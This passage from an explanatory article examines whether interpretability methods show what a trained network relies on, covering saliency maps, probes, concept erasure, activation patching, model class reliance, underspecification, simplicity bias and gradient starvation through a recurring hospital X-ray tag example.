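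The formula for Integrated Gradients helps explain this, because it multiplies by the pixel's distance from the baseline (normally zero). A white pixel can therefore get a high score if white is coded as 1, but it gets zero if white is coded as 0, however strongly the network relies on it. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance, which suggests that they respond more to edges.

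A second experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. In the confounded training set, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. The resulting networks scored 0.97 when the test images had the same link between lightness and class, and 0.64 when lightness was balanced. For four of the five methods, the importance assigned to lightness again depended mainly on how bright the test image was. Deconvolution did better, giving lightness extra importance in darkened and brightened images only for the confounded networks.

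Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps reveal little about what a network has learned. However, a high score for the watermark isn't always a false sign of reliance. The networks trained without watermarks scored up to 0.05 lower when test images had them, so the watermark must have changed some of their outputs. The balanced networks may also have used it as a suppressor. The maps don't show whether a network uses the watermark as evidence for "dog" or whether the watermark merely disrupts its outputs. A flip test can distinguish these cases by measuring whether adding the watermark consistently raises the probability of "dog".

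The experiments used one standard type of convolutional network and each method's default settings, so other combinations might do better. They also did not measure whether the methods assigned even more importance to the animals than to the watermark.

### Comparing a map with other models

A map that highlights an artifact is weak evidence of a shortcut if the method would also highlight the artifact for a model without the shortcut. Suppose that a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that its model uses the tag as a shortcut, and a heatmap then highlights the tag. Suppose also that the method highlights visible tags for 95% of models with the shortcut and 90% of models without it. The probability of a shortcut rises only to

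0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%.

If the method highlighted tags for only 10% of models without the shortcut, the probability would rise to 90%. The map is the same in both cases, so the hospital can't learn the false-alarm rate from its own model, however many maps it makes. It needs comparison models.

The comparison models should be trained on X-rays in which the tag is equally common among sick and healthy patients. Training them on images without tags could be misleading, because unfamiliar watermarks got the most importance in Clark and colleagues' experiment. If the map gives the tag much more importance for the hospital's model than for any comparison model, it is better evidence that the hospital's model relies on the tag.

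But a hospital that knows enough to build these comparison models can run a flip test on its own model, which takes less work and tests reliance directly. Heatmaps are more useful earlier, for suggesting which features to test.

Saliency maps will still miss some features. *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022), an interactive article by Google PAIR, gives the example of a model that tells cats from dogs by their colour. Its maps highlight the animals' faces and bodies, as one would hope from a good model.

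### Artifacts missing from the test image

It is also hard to tell from a heatmap of a test image that the model reacted to something missing. In another of Google PAIR's examples, half of the cats in the training images had a watermark. The model mistook many cats without watermarks for dogs, but few of the heatmaps for these mistakes highlighted the area where the watermark would have been. The missing watermark probably caused many of the mistakes, although, according to the article, some may have had other causes.

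Training-data attribution looks for the cause in the training images instead. It ranks them by their influence on a given prediction. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, extend this idea to show which part of each training image mattered. Their method has two steps:

1. Measure how similarly the test image and a training image would change the network's weights if the network trained on each. The measure is S = cos(∇L(test), ∇L(train)), where L is the loss and ∇ is its slope with respect to the weights. If S is positive, a small training step on the training image would also reduce the loss on the test image.
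2. Calculate how S would change with each pixel of the training image. The pixels with the largest effects form the map.

Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the sheep images. The network then mistook many sheep without the square for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in the test image, which did not reveal the cause. Their method identified training images of sheep with the red square as the most influential, and its maps highlighted the square.

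They checked the maps on a dataset of small photographs by keeping the highest-scoring 20% of a training image's pixels and replacing the rest with an average colour. One training step on this image reduced the loss on the test image by 0.08 on average, while a step on an image that kept a random 20% of its pixels increased it by 0.08. The advantage over random pixels was no longer statistically significant when they kept 70% of the pixels.

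A red square is also highly salient, so a single map of it is open to the same objection as the watermark maps. But Bacha and George gradually increased the share of training images that contained the square. As the share rose, accuracy on sheep without the square fell and the square became more important in the maps. This is better evidence because it compares networks that rely on the square to different degrees.

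The method requires the training images and the network's weights, which a hospital that buys a finished model may not have. Somebody also has to notice what the highlighted regions have in common, and can then paste the red square into the misclassified photograph to see whether the answer changes from "cow" to "sheep".

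## Features a model holds internally but does not use

Models A and C give the same output on every X-ray, but they differ in their internal states, the numbers they compute between input and output. Of the two, only A's state includes a number for the hospital tag, and A's output layer gives that number no weight.

A tester can show this with a probe, a small model trained to read a feature from another model's internal state. The tester freezes the weights of A and C, replaces their output layers, and trains the new layers to predict whether the X-ray has a tag. On test images where the tag and the lesion sign are independent, A's new layer is right every time, while C's is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. This shows that A could use the tag and C could not.

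The tag and the lesion sign must be independent in the probe's data, because otherwise a probe on C could predict the tag from the lesion sign. Of every 100 X-rays at the training hospital, 41 have both, 41 have neither, 9 have only the lesion sign and 9 have only the tag. A probe on C that predicts a tag exactly when the lesion sign is present is right on 82 of them, although C has never received a tag. Keeping only 9 images from each group makes the two features independent, and the probe's accuracy falls to 50%. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, balanced their data in a similar way before training the probes they used for evaluation.

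If C's probe still scored above 50% on the balanced images, some proxy for the tag, such as the scanner's contrast, would have remained after the painting. Researchers have similarly found information about patients' race in networks trained on medical images.

### Encoded, decodable and used

Su and Zhang define three properties that people often run together. Write M for the feature, φ for the internal state and f for the model's output:

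- **Encoded:** I(φ; M) > δ for some δ > 0. Here I is mutual information, which is zero only if the state and the feature are statistically independent.
- **Decodable:** some readout R in a chosen family satisfies E[ℓ(R(φ), M)] < ε, meaning that its average loss ℓ is below a tolerance ε.
- **Used:** P(f | do(M = m₁)) differs from P(f | do(M = m₂)) for some values m₁ and m₂. The "do" means that somebody sets M to that value.

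Whether a feature is encoded depends on the state and the feature. Whether it is decodable also depends on the readouts and the tolerance, and whether it is used depends on the classifier. The tag is encoded and decodable in models A and B, but only B uses it. In model C, the tag is not encoded, decodable or used.

The earlier example of a state that keeps only M² is Su and Zhang's proof that encoding does not imply decodability. The state narrows M down to two values, +m and −m, but every readout is a function g(M²), which gives the same answer for both. Its average squared error is

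E[g²] − 2E[gM] + E[M²].

The middle term is zero because +m and −m are equally likely and cancel. The last term is the variance of M, which is 1, so no readout does better than one that always outputs zero.

This result depends on the choice of loss. Under squared error, knowing the size of M without its sign does not reduce the loss. But if M took the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the readout had to predict the exact value, M² would raise its accuracy from 25% to 50%.

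A state can also hold the whole feature in a form that a simple probe cannot read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* measures what a family V of readouts can extract as

I_V(φ → M) = H_V(M) − H_V(M | φ),

where each H_V is the lowest average log loss that a readout in V can reach, first without the state and then with it. Suppose two yes-or-no neurons differ when the tag is present and match when it is absent, and all four patterns are equally common. The best logistic regression on the two neurons gives a probability of 50% for every pattern, so it extracts 0 bits. A probe with a hidden layer can compare the neurons and extract the full bit.

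The paper proves that a model does not necessarily use a feature that can be decoded from its state. The proof uses an example similar to model A, in which the state holds both M and Z but the output depends only on Z.

A model can also use a feature that some of its layers do not encode. The earlier model outputs "disease" when exactly one of the lesion sign and the tag is present. Suppose its last layer holds a single number, 1 for "disease" and 0 otherwise. If the lesion sign is present on half of the images and independent of the tag, that number is 1 on half of the images with a tag and half of those without. No probe for the tag on this layer can then beat chance, even though adding or removing the tag changes every output. This is a counterexample to the claim in *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) that a model cannot use information if a probe for it does no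 better than chance. A probe on an earlier layer, where the model still holds the two features separately, would find the tag.

### Probing for features that training did not need

Networks often hold features that their task did not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. The researchers then trained probes to read the tense of new sentences from each network's internal state.

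For one type of network, the probes were right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, where guessing gives 50%. The other types gave similar pairs of figures. The probes could not have succeeded by memorising verbs, because their training and test sentences shared no verbs.

Much of the information about tense came from the word embeddings the networks started with. These are lists of numbers that represent words, and earlier training on other text had produced them. In a separate comparison on the full training data, starting from random embeddings instead cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. A probe of a finished network can therefore detect information that came from an earlier stage of training.

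Ravichander and colleagues did not test whether changing a verb's tense changed the networks' answers. A network that has seen only past-tense verbs could respond arbitrarily to a present-tense verb. The experiment shows that a probe can find a feature that was useless in training, but it does not show that the networks ignored that feature.

The researchers also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. When the researchers shrank the internal state from 600 numbers to 10, accuracy on the task stayed about the same but the probes did worse, which suggests that small states hold less irrelevant information.

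### Losing a feature or merely not needing it

*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) produced both situations from a single task. The label depends on two independent variables, S, which is −1 or +1, and T, which runs from 1 to 5. When S is +1, the probability of a positive label rises from 55% to 95% in 10-point steps as T increases. When S is −1, it falls from 45% to 5% in the same steps. S alone determines which label is more likely, but an accurate probability also requires T.

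A state is "Bayes-sufficient" if it holds enough information to give the best possible answer under a given loss. A state that holds only S is enough to choose the more likely label, but not to report the probability.

Sevetlidis trained networks on inputs that contained a strong signal for S, weaker signals for T, and noise. Some learned to name the likelier label and others to report its probability, with either a narrow ("tight") or a wide internal layer. He then froze the networks and trained probes on them. The average accuracies over 30 random seeds were:

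| Training and layer | Probe for S | Probe for T | Probe for S and T together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, tight | 100% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| Label, wide | 100% | 31.3% | 37.3% |
| Probability, tight | 99.9% | 27.6% | 47.7% |
| Probability, wide | 100% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| No training, wide | 86.0% | 34.7% | 31.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The tight label network lost almost all information about T. Its joint probe scored 21.2%, barely above the 20% that comes from reading S and guessing T. The wide label network kept more information about T, although its task did not require it, and a new output layer could use that information.

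The tight network's inability to use T depends on its current weights. An equally tight layer kept much more of T when the task was to report probabilities, so retraining the whole network could restore the information. In model C, by contrast, no change to the weights would bring back the tag. Anyone who claims that a model cannot use a feature should therefore state which parts of the model may change.

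The untrained network shows why a probe needs a baseline. A probe for T scored higher on the untrained network than on the wide label network, because a random transformation of the input preserves some of the input's information. A score above chance is therefore not evidence that training taught the network to represent T. Sevetlidis also trained probes on shuffled values of the combined variable, and these scored near chance, which rules out a leak in the procedure.

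The probe for T alone underestimates how accurately T can be read from the probability networks. In the tight network, the probe for T alone was correct 27.6% of the time, while the joint probe identified both variables correctly 47.7% of the time and so must have been right about T at least that often. The gap probably arises because raising T raises the probability when S is +1 and lowers it when S is −1, so a simple readout that treats both cases alike misses much of the pattern.

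The wide label network holds T and plausibly ignores it, but Sevetlidis did not test whether the network's output depends on T. One could test this by changing only T's part of the input and seeing whether the output changes.

He found a similar pattern in photographs of 277 species from 40 biological families. A probe could still name the species from networks trained only to name the family, with 42.9% accuracy when the networks had a wide layer and 31.5% when they had a narrow one. All the networks started from one already trained on other photographs, and a probe on that original network reached 46.2%. Training on families had therefore removed some information about species.

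### A failed probe on drone videos

A probe may also fail because the tester has too little data. Su and Zhang audited AeroIntent, a benchmark in which classifiers sort short videos of simulated drone flights into five intentions, such as "reconnaissance" and "strike". They investigated whether classifiers rely on radial velocity, the speed at which the drone approaches or recedes. They trained their own classifiers, so their findings do not directly describe the classifier behind the benchmark's published score.

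They first checked the velocity measurements. Velocity reconstructed from the video and depth data disagreed with the simulator's record about the direction of movement on 7 of 20 flight programs, so they used the simulator's record. They also found that the velocity was recoverable in principle, because a description of the drone's path over the same 16 frames correlated with it at 0.90. But the drone's apparent size, the most direct visual clue, changed by an average of only 0.26% over those frames.

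Su and Zhang next trained linear probes on five kinds of internal state and video features. The highest positive correlation between a probe's predictions and the true velocity, across all flights, was 0.08. This is weak evidence that the classifiers lack information about velocity, because the test had little chance of detecting it. The 176 videos show only 22 flight programs, each flown by eight versions of the drone, so for velocity they provide about as much evidence as 31 independent videos. Su and Zhang calculated that a correlation would have to reach 0.599 for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

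They checked this limit by planting signals of known strength. When they added a signal directly to the numbers the probe reads, the test detected a correlation of 0.6 in 99% of trials but one of 0.3 in only 4%. When they added the signal earlier, before a step that compresses 512 numbers to two, the test never detected it, even at a correlation of 0.79, because the compression discarded it. A failed probe can mean that the state lacks the feature, that the readout cannot extract it, or that the sample is too small. Planting a signal is a good way to check the last two explanations before accepting the first.

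The classifiers' accuracy appeared to come largely from recognising flight programs and from still images. A classifier that used only the position and size of the drone's outline was right 94.3% of the time when the training data included other flights of the same program, but only 40.8% of the time when the test programs were new. A classifier based on the images reached about 65% on new programs.

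The image classifier averages its features over the 16 frames, so it cannot use their order. Shuffling the frames therefore left every prediction unchanged, and a clip of an approaching drone gets the same answer when played backwards. This is stronger evidence than the failed probes because it follows from how the classifier works.

Su and Zhang could not test directly whether the other classifiers use radial velocity. No two videos show the same program and the same drone at different velocities, and no one can produce such a pair from the public data. Su and Zhang therefore describe their evidence about use as associational.

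### Erasing a feature from the internal state

A tester who cannot easily change a feature in the input may be able to change it inside the model. For example, nobody can remove a word's part of speech from a sentence and leave the rest intact. In amnesic probing, the tester erases the feature from the model's internal state and measures how the output changes.

Elazar and colleagues used a form of linear concept erasure called iterative nullspace projection. For a feature with two values, it has three steps:

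1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature from the internal state h. The probe's weights give a direction w.
2. Remove everything in h that lies along that direction: h − [(w · h)/(w · w)]w.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common value.

They applied it to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They erased each property from the final internal state, just before the layer that predicts the word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict, in which case its accuracy was about 94% before any erasure:

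| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

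Probes could easily detect phrase boundaries, but erasing that information slightly improved word prediction. Erasing part-of-speech information hurt prediction far more than removing random directions did. Probe accuracy for a property was therefore a poor guide to how much the final layer depended on it.

Despite the finding about phrase boundaries, BERT may have used them in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues point out. The final layer may also make slight use of them when the word is hidden from BERT, as in its original training. In that setting, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a point in each case.

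Erasure can also remove too much. Suppose a tester applies the procedure to model A using X-rays from the training hospital. The first probe finds the tag's number, and the procedure erases it. But the lesion sign still predicts the tag with 82% accuracy, so the procedure erases that too. A's accuracy then falls from 90% to 50%, which wrongly suggests that A uses the tag. On X-rays where the two features are independent, the procedure stops after erasing the tag, and A's outputs don't change.

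To check for this kind of damage, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct value of the erased property and retrained its output layer. For the detailed part of speech, accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7%. For a word's grammatical relation to other words, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had probably removed other information.

### Replacing a feature

A tester can also replace a feature's value instead of erasing it. In activation patching, the tester runs the model on two inputs, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output follows the copied value. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, explains that amnesic probing, which erases the feature, tests what happens without the information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

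Canby and colleagues compared erasure and replacement on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They changed the number (singular or plural) of the subject inside the model and used separate probes to score each intervention on two measures:

- **Completeness:** how closely the probe's reading of the subject's number matches the intended result. After replacement, this should be the new value. After erasure, the probe should find singular and plural equally likely.
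- **Selectivity:** how little the intervention changes the probe's reading of the other noun's number.

The combined score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either score is low. Doing nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of zero, so its combined score is zero. An intervention with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets only 0.18.

No method was reliable in every layer, and more complete methods were generally less selective. Replacement was far more reliable than erasure. Linear methods worked better in later layers, and nonlinear ones in early and middle layers. The more reliable interventions also changed BERT's behaviour more.

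An unchanged output after a weak intervention is poor evidence that the model ignores the feature, because enough of the feature may remain to produce the same answer. A tester should first show that the intervention changed the encoded feature without changing other features. But the scores used to show this come from probes, so they have the same limits as probes.

### Compensation by other components

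Even an intervention that removes a feature completely and changes nothing else can make a model seem not to use the feature when it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier work in which researchers disabled attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. Later components partly made up for the loss, by amounts that varied from input to input.

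Suppose one component adds 3 to a model's "disease" score when it detects the tag, and a later component adds 2 only if the first is inactive. Disabling the first component lowers the score by 1 instead of 3. If the score was 2 above the threshold, the diagnosis stays the same. If the tester also holds the later component at its original value, the score falls by the full 3.

Interventions can also exaggerate a component's role. Hu and colleagues note that suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits that depend on the region, so its immediate effect does not isolate what the region itself does.

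### Pathways that are normally idle

An intervention may also produce an internal state that no real input would produce, and so activate a part of the model that is normally idle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention produced such states. The geometry of the states makes this likely. For example, if natural states fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but replacing the second number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

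This is often harmless, because later layers may not respond to the difference. But Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which it matters. The state has four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed three ReLU neurons:

- Neuron 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- Neuron 2: h₂ − 0.5
- Neuron 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

Each neuron outputs 0 if its sum is negative. The network chooses class A if the three outputs add up to more than 0, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, the intervention adds the difference between the average A state and the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

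| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds both times, but on the first B state it works only through neuron 3, which is inactive in every natural state. A tester who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network uses this mechanism. Reliance concerns changes to the input, so an effect that requires a state no input can produce is not evidence of reliance.

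*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) measured how often this happens by adding idle pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not affect the models' normal answers. After each successful intervention, the researchers switched the pathways off to see whether the result depended on them.

The danger was greatest when a training procedure searched for the internal direction that best changed the answer. For the three kinds of planted pathway that pushed neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the search's successes on a task that required choosing "he" or "she" came mainly through the planted pathways. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share was at most 7% in the smallest model but reached 76% in the largest. Checking how unusual the changed state looked did not help identify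 false successes on the pronoun task, because the states behind them were, if anything, closer to natural ones than the states behind genuine successes.

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does in ordinary models, so Liu and Chen also tested the original models. Their method limits later neurons to their normal ranges and measures how much of the effect disappears. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside those ranges. The main exception was a search in one model that excluded the most obvious directions, where about 30% of the successes on the verb task showed signs of an abnormal pathway.

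This is reassuring about standard interventions, but the method can miss false successes when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal. In models with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80–94% of the false successes in which individual neurons left their normal ranges.

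## Why training leaves one model using a feature and another ignoring it

Models A and B make the same number of mistakes at the training hospital. Training that only minimises the error rate therefore does not favour A, which uses the lesion sign, over B, which uses the tag. Researchers have studied how much equally accurate models can differ in their reliance on a feature, and what makes training use one feature and ignore another.

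### The range of reliance across good models

Fisher and colleagues measure the variation with model class reliance. The analyst chooses a family of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε, and keeps every model in the family whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's. Each model's reliance ratio is its loss with the feature scrambled divided by its ordinary loss. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance ratio among the models kept.

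In the X-ray example, an accurate rule has to follow the lesion sign and the tag when they agree. When they disagree, it can give either answer without affecting its error rate. Four rules therefore reach the best possible error rate:

| The rule outputs "disease" if | Error rate | Error rate with tags scrambled | Reliance ratio for the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lesion sign is present (model A) | 10% | 10% | 1 |
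| Both are present | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| At least one is present | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| The tag is present (model B) | 10% | 50% | 5 |

The range for the tag runs from 1 to 5. The lower end of 1 means that some good model ignores the tag, and the upper end of 5 means that another good model depends on it entirely. Every good model would need the tag if the lower end were well above 1, and none would gain much from it if the upper end were close to 1.

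Better core features narrow the range of models with near-best accuracy. If the lesion sign matched the label on 95% of images, model A's error rate would fall to 5%, while B's would stay at 10% and the two mixed rules would be at 7.5%. Only A would then be within a tolerance of one percentage point of the best error rate. Accuracy would determine whether the trained model used the feature, as long as training found the most accurate model.

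Fisher and colleagues used this method in their study of the reoffending program COMPAS, with the scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their models predict the score, not whether somebody reoffended. They kept the models whose squared error was within about 10% of the reference model's:

| Features scrambled together | Reliance ratio of the reference model | Range across good models |
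|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00–1.56 |
| Age, number of priors, and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77–3.61 |

A model in this family can reproduce the scores well without race and sex, but not without the other three features. Someone who examined only the reference model would find a ratio of 1.09 and not learn that a nearly equally good model could have a ratio of 1.56. But the second row does not rule out racial bias in COMPAS. Fisher and colleagues point out that prior convictions can be a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between groups for reasons other than crime rates.

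*Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* examines models that predict reoffending within two years. Race was important in the single best model, but its average importance across 350 nearly optimal models was not significant, so race is not generally needed for this prediction. If a court uses the best model, this finding does not justify that model's reliance on race, but the court could replace it with little loss of accuracy.

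### Underspecification

Fisher and colleagues could not calculate the range for neural networks and called this an open problem. A simpler approach is to train the same network several times and see how much the results differ.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, did this for systems in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Their test has three steps:

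1. Train the model several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, which sets the initial weights.
2. Check that the resulting models score about the same on ordinary held-out data.
3. Run stress tests, such as comparing subgroups, using data from another source, or changing one property of each input, and see whether the models now differ from each other.

D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every application they examined. The variation between models matters because a uniform drop in performance would have a different explanation, which they call a structural failure. In a structural failure, the spurious feature carries information that the core features lack, so the most accurate model on the training data has to use it. Their example is the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious skin lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment,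 which may have relied on information missing from the photograph.

The X-ray example can be either kind of failure. If the hospital counts only errors, the problem is underspecified, because A and B tie. If it rewards accurate probabilities, the best model uses both the tag and the lesion sign, and changing the seed will not help. More data from the same hospital would not solve either problem.

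Underspecification also limits a flip test's result to the model tested. If a hospital finds no reliance on the tag and then retrains its model with a new seed, it has to repeat the test.

### Features that are easier to read

Training favours some features consistently, so the seed explains only part of the difference. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They first trained probes on two standard image networks that still had random weights. The probes predicted colour most accurately, then shape, then texture.

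They then trained the networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. When the features were colour and shape, probes on the trained networks could read colour much better than shape. When they were shape and texture, the probes could read shape better. In both cases, training had favoured the feature that was easier to read from the untrained network.

Training also partly suppressed the feature the model did not come to rely on. In some layers, probes decoded shape less accurately after training than before, even though shape predicted every label. But probes could often still recover some information about the suppressed feature.

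A further experiment is more informative because it also measured reliance. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum can extract. The other half carried a hard feature, which requires an "exclusive or" (checking whether exactly one of two conditions holds). The researchers varied how often the easy feature matched the label but kept the hard feature's match rate at 90%. They measured reliance on each feature by testing the networks on data where the other feature was uninformative.

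The networks relied on the hard feature when the easy one was useless, but when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, they relied more on it, even though the hard feature was still the better guide. A network's reliance on a feature therefore depends on both how well the feature predicts the label (its predictivity) and how easily the network can extract it (its availability). A network can rely more on a feature that is moderately less predictive if that feature is more available.

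The experiment also suggests that a network may still represent the easy features it ignores but may never have computed the hard ones. Probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. More flexible probes did little better.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple models. Researchers had often cited it as a reason neural networks work well on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also make a network ignore useful features. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces needed in a boundary that separates the classes as well as possible using that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other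 needs one piece, while a feature that is near zero for one class and far from zero, in either direction, for the other needs two.

"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" (Shah et al., 2020) proves that a network with one hidden layer ends up relying almost entirely on the simpler of two features when one can be separated by a single threshold and the other needs two. A short calculation shows why. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let x₁ = y, and let x₂ be 0 when y = −1 and either +1 or −1, equally often, when y = +1. Either feature alone determines the label. But the average of y × x₁ is 1, while the average of y × x₂ is 0, because the +1 and −1 values of x₂ cancel. The neurons' weights are random at the start of training, so each neuron is active on a mixture of inputs from both classes. The average update to the weight for x₁ is therefore large and consistent, while the average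 update to the weight for x₂ is close to zero. By the time the network could begin to use x₂, it already classifies the examples correctly with x₁.

In the theorem, training keeps the weight on x₂ close to its small initial value, not at exactly zero. The network may therefore still rely on x₂ very slightly, as the income and credit networks do on protected attributes.

Shah and colleagues found the same effect in larger networks. They trained four standard image networks on paired pictures, with a handwritten 0 above a car in one class and a handwritten 1 above a truck in the other. All four reached 100% accuracy. Replacing the vehicle with one from a random image had essentially no effect on their outputs, while replacing the digit reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet a network trained on the vehicles alone was 95.4% accurate, so the vehicles were useful and could be learned.

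The bias can make a model less accurate even on data from the same source. In another experiment, a classifier could reach at most 95% accuracy using the one simple feature, but 100% using any one of several complex features. Networks trained on all the features relied only on the simple one and reached about 95%. When the researchers removed it, the same kind of network reached 100%. So training may not find model A even when the core feature is more accurate.

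These datasets were artificial, partly because it is hard to say what the features of a natural image are. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later gave a rigorous definition of simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and established the effect for them, but deeper networks trained on more natural images often show a weaker version. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and varied how many training images showed a bird against the "wrong" background. It had already learned from other photographs before this training. Its accuracy on birds against the wrong background was:

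| Share of training images with the wrong background | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 84% |
| 25% | 95% | 74% |
| 5% | 78% | 46% |
| 0% | 34% | 22% |

In the last row, the background predicted every training label. A network that used only the background would have been wrong about nearly all of these test images, but this one got between a fifth and a third of them right. It relied heavily on the background but didn't completely ignore the bird. When counterexamples made up only 5% of the training images, accuracy more than doubled in both groups.

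### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network learns first, and gradient starvation helps explain why it may never learn the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks (2018)* introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the push from each example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. In an untrained network, p is about 50%, so 1 − p is about 0.5. Once the tag alone has raised p to 99%, 1 − p is 0.01 and the push is about 50 times weaker. The network then learns almost nothing about lesions from an X-ray that has both a tag and a lesion sign.

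Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a version of this for very wide networks, whose outputs are approximately linear in their weights. They considered two features that tend to occur in the same examples. Let s₁ and s₂ be the features' strengths in the training data, with s₁ larger, and let z₂ be the network's response to the weaker feature at the end of training. They showed that

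dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0,

so strengthening one feature reduces the network's final response to the other, although the other is as informative as before.

The best-known test in "Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" trains a network to tell low handwritten digits from high ones when each digit is coloured red or green. Colour matches the label on 80% of images in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, but on only 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. Adding a penalty on large outputs raised test accuracy to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The penalty keeps the network from becoming so confident in one feature that training stops strengthening the others.

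The low score without the penalty is weaker evidence of starvation than it seems. The dataset's designers changed a quarter of the labels at random, so shape can predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicts 85% in training. A classifier that minimised errors would follow colour every time, even if it had learned shape perfectly. This is what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. The researchers also used test images to choose the strength of the penalty, as was usual for this dataset, so the improvement shows what the penalty can do under favourable conditions.

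A test with photographs of celebrities is more convincing, because the core feature is visible. The task was to tell blond from dark hair, and only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on the worst group, blond men. A version of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2% but lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%.

Networks trained with the penalty still used the spurious feature. On digit images with the shape removed and only the colour left, networks trained with and without the penalty were both right 9.4% of the time, which means both followed the misleading colour. Unlike the other network, the one trained with the penalty had also learned shape and was less confident about colour, so shape usually determined its prediction when both were present. A flip test would still detect its reliance on colour.

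### Feature strength in language models

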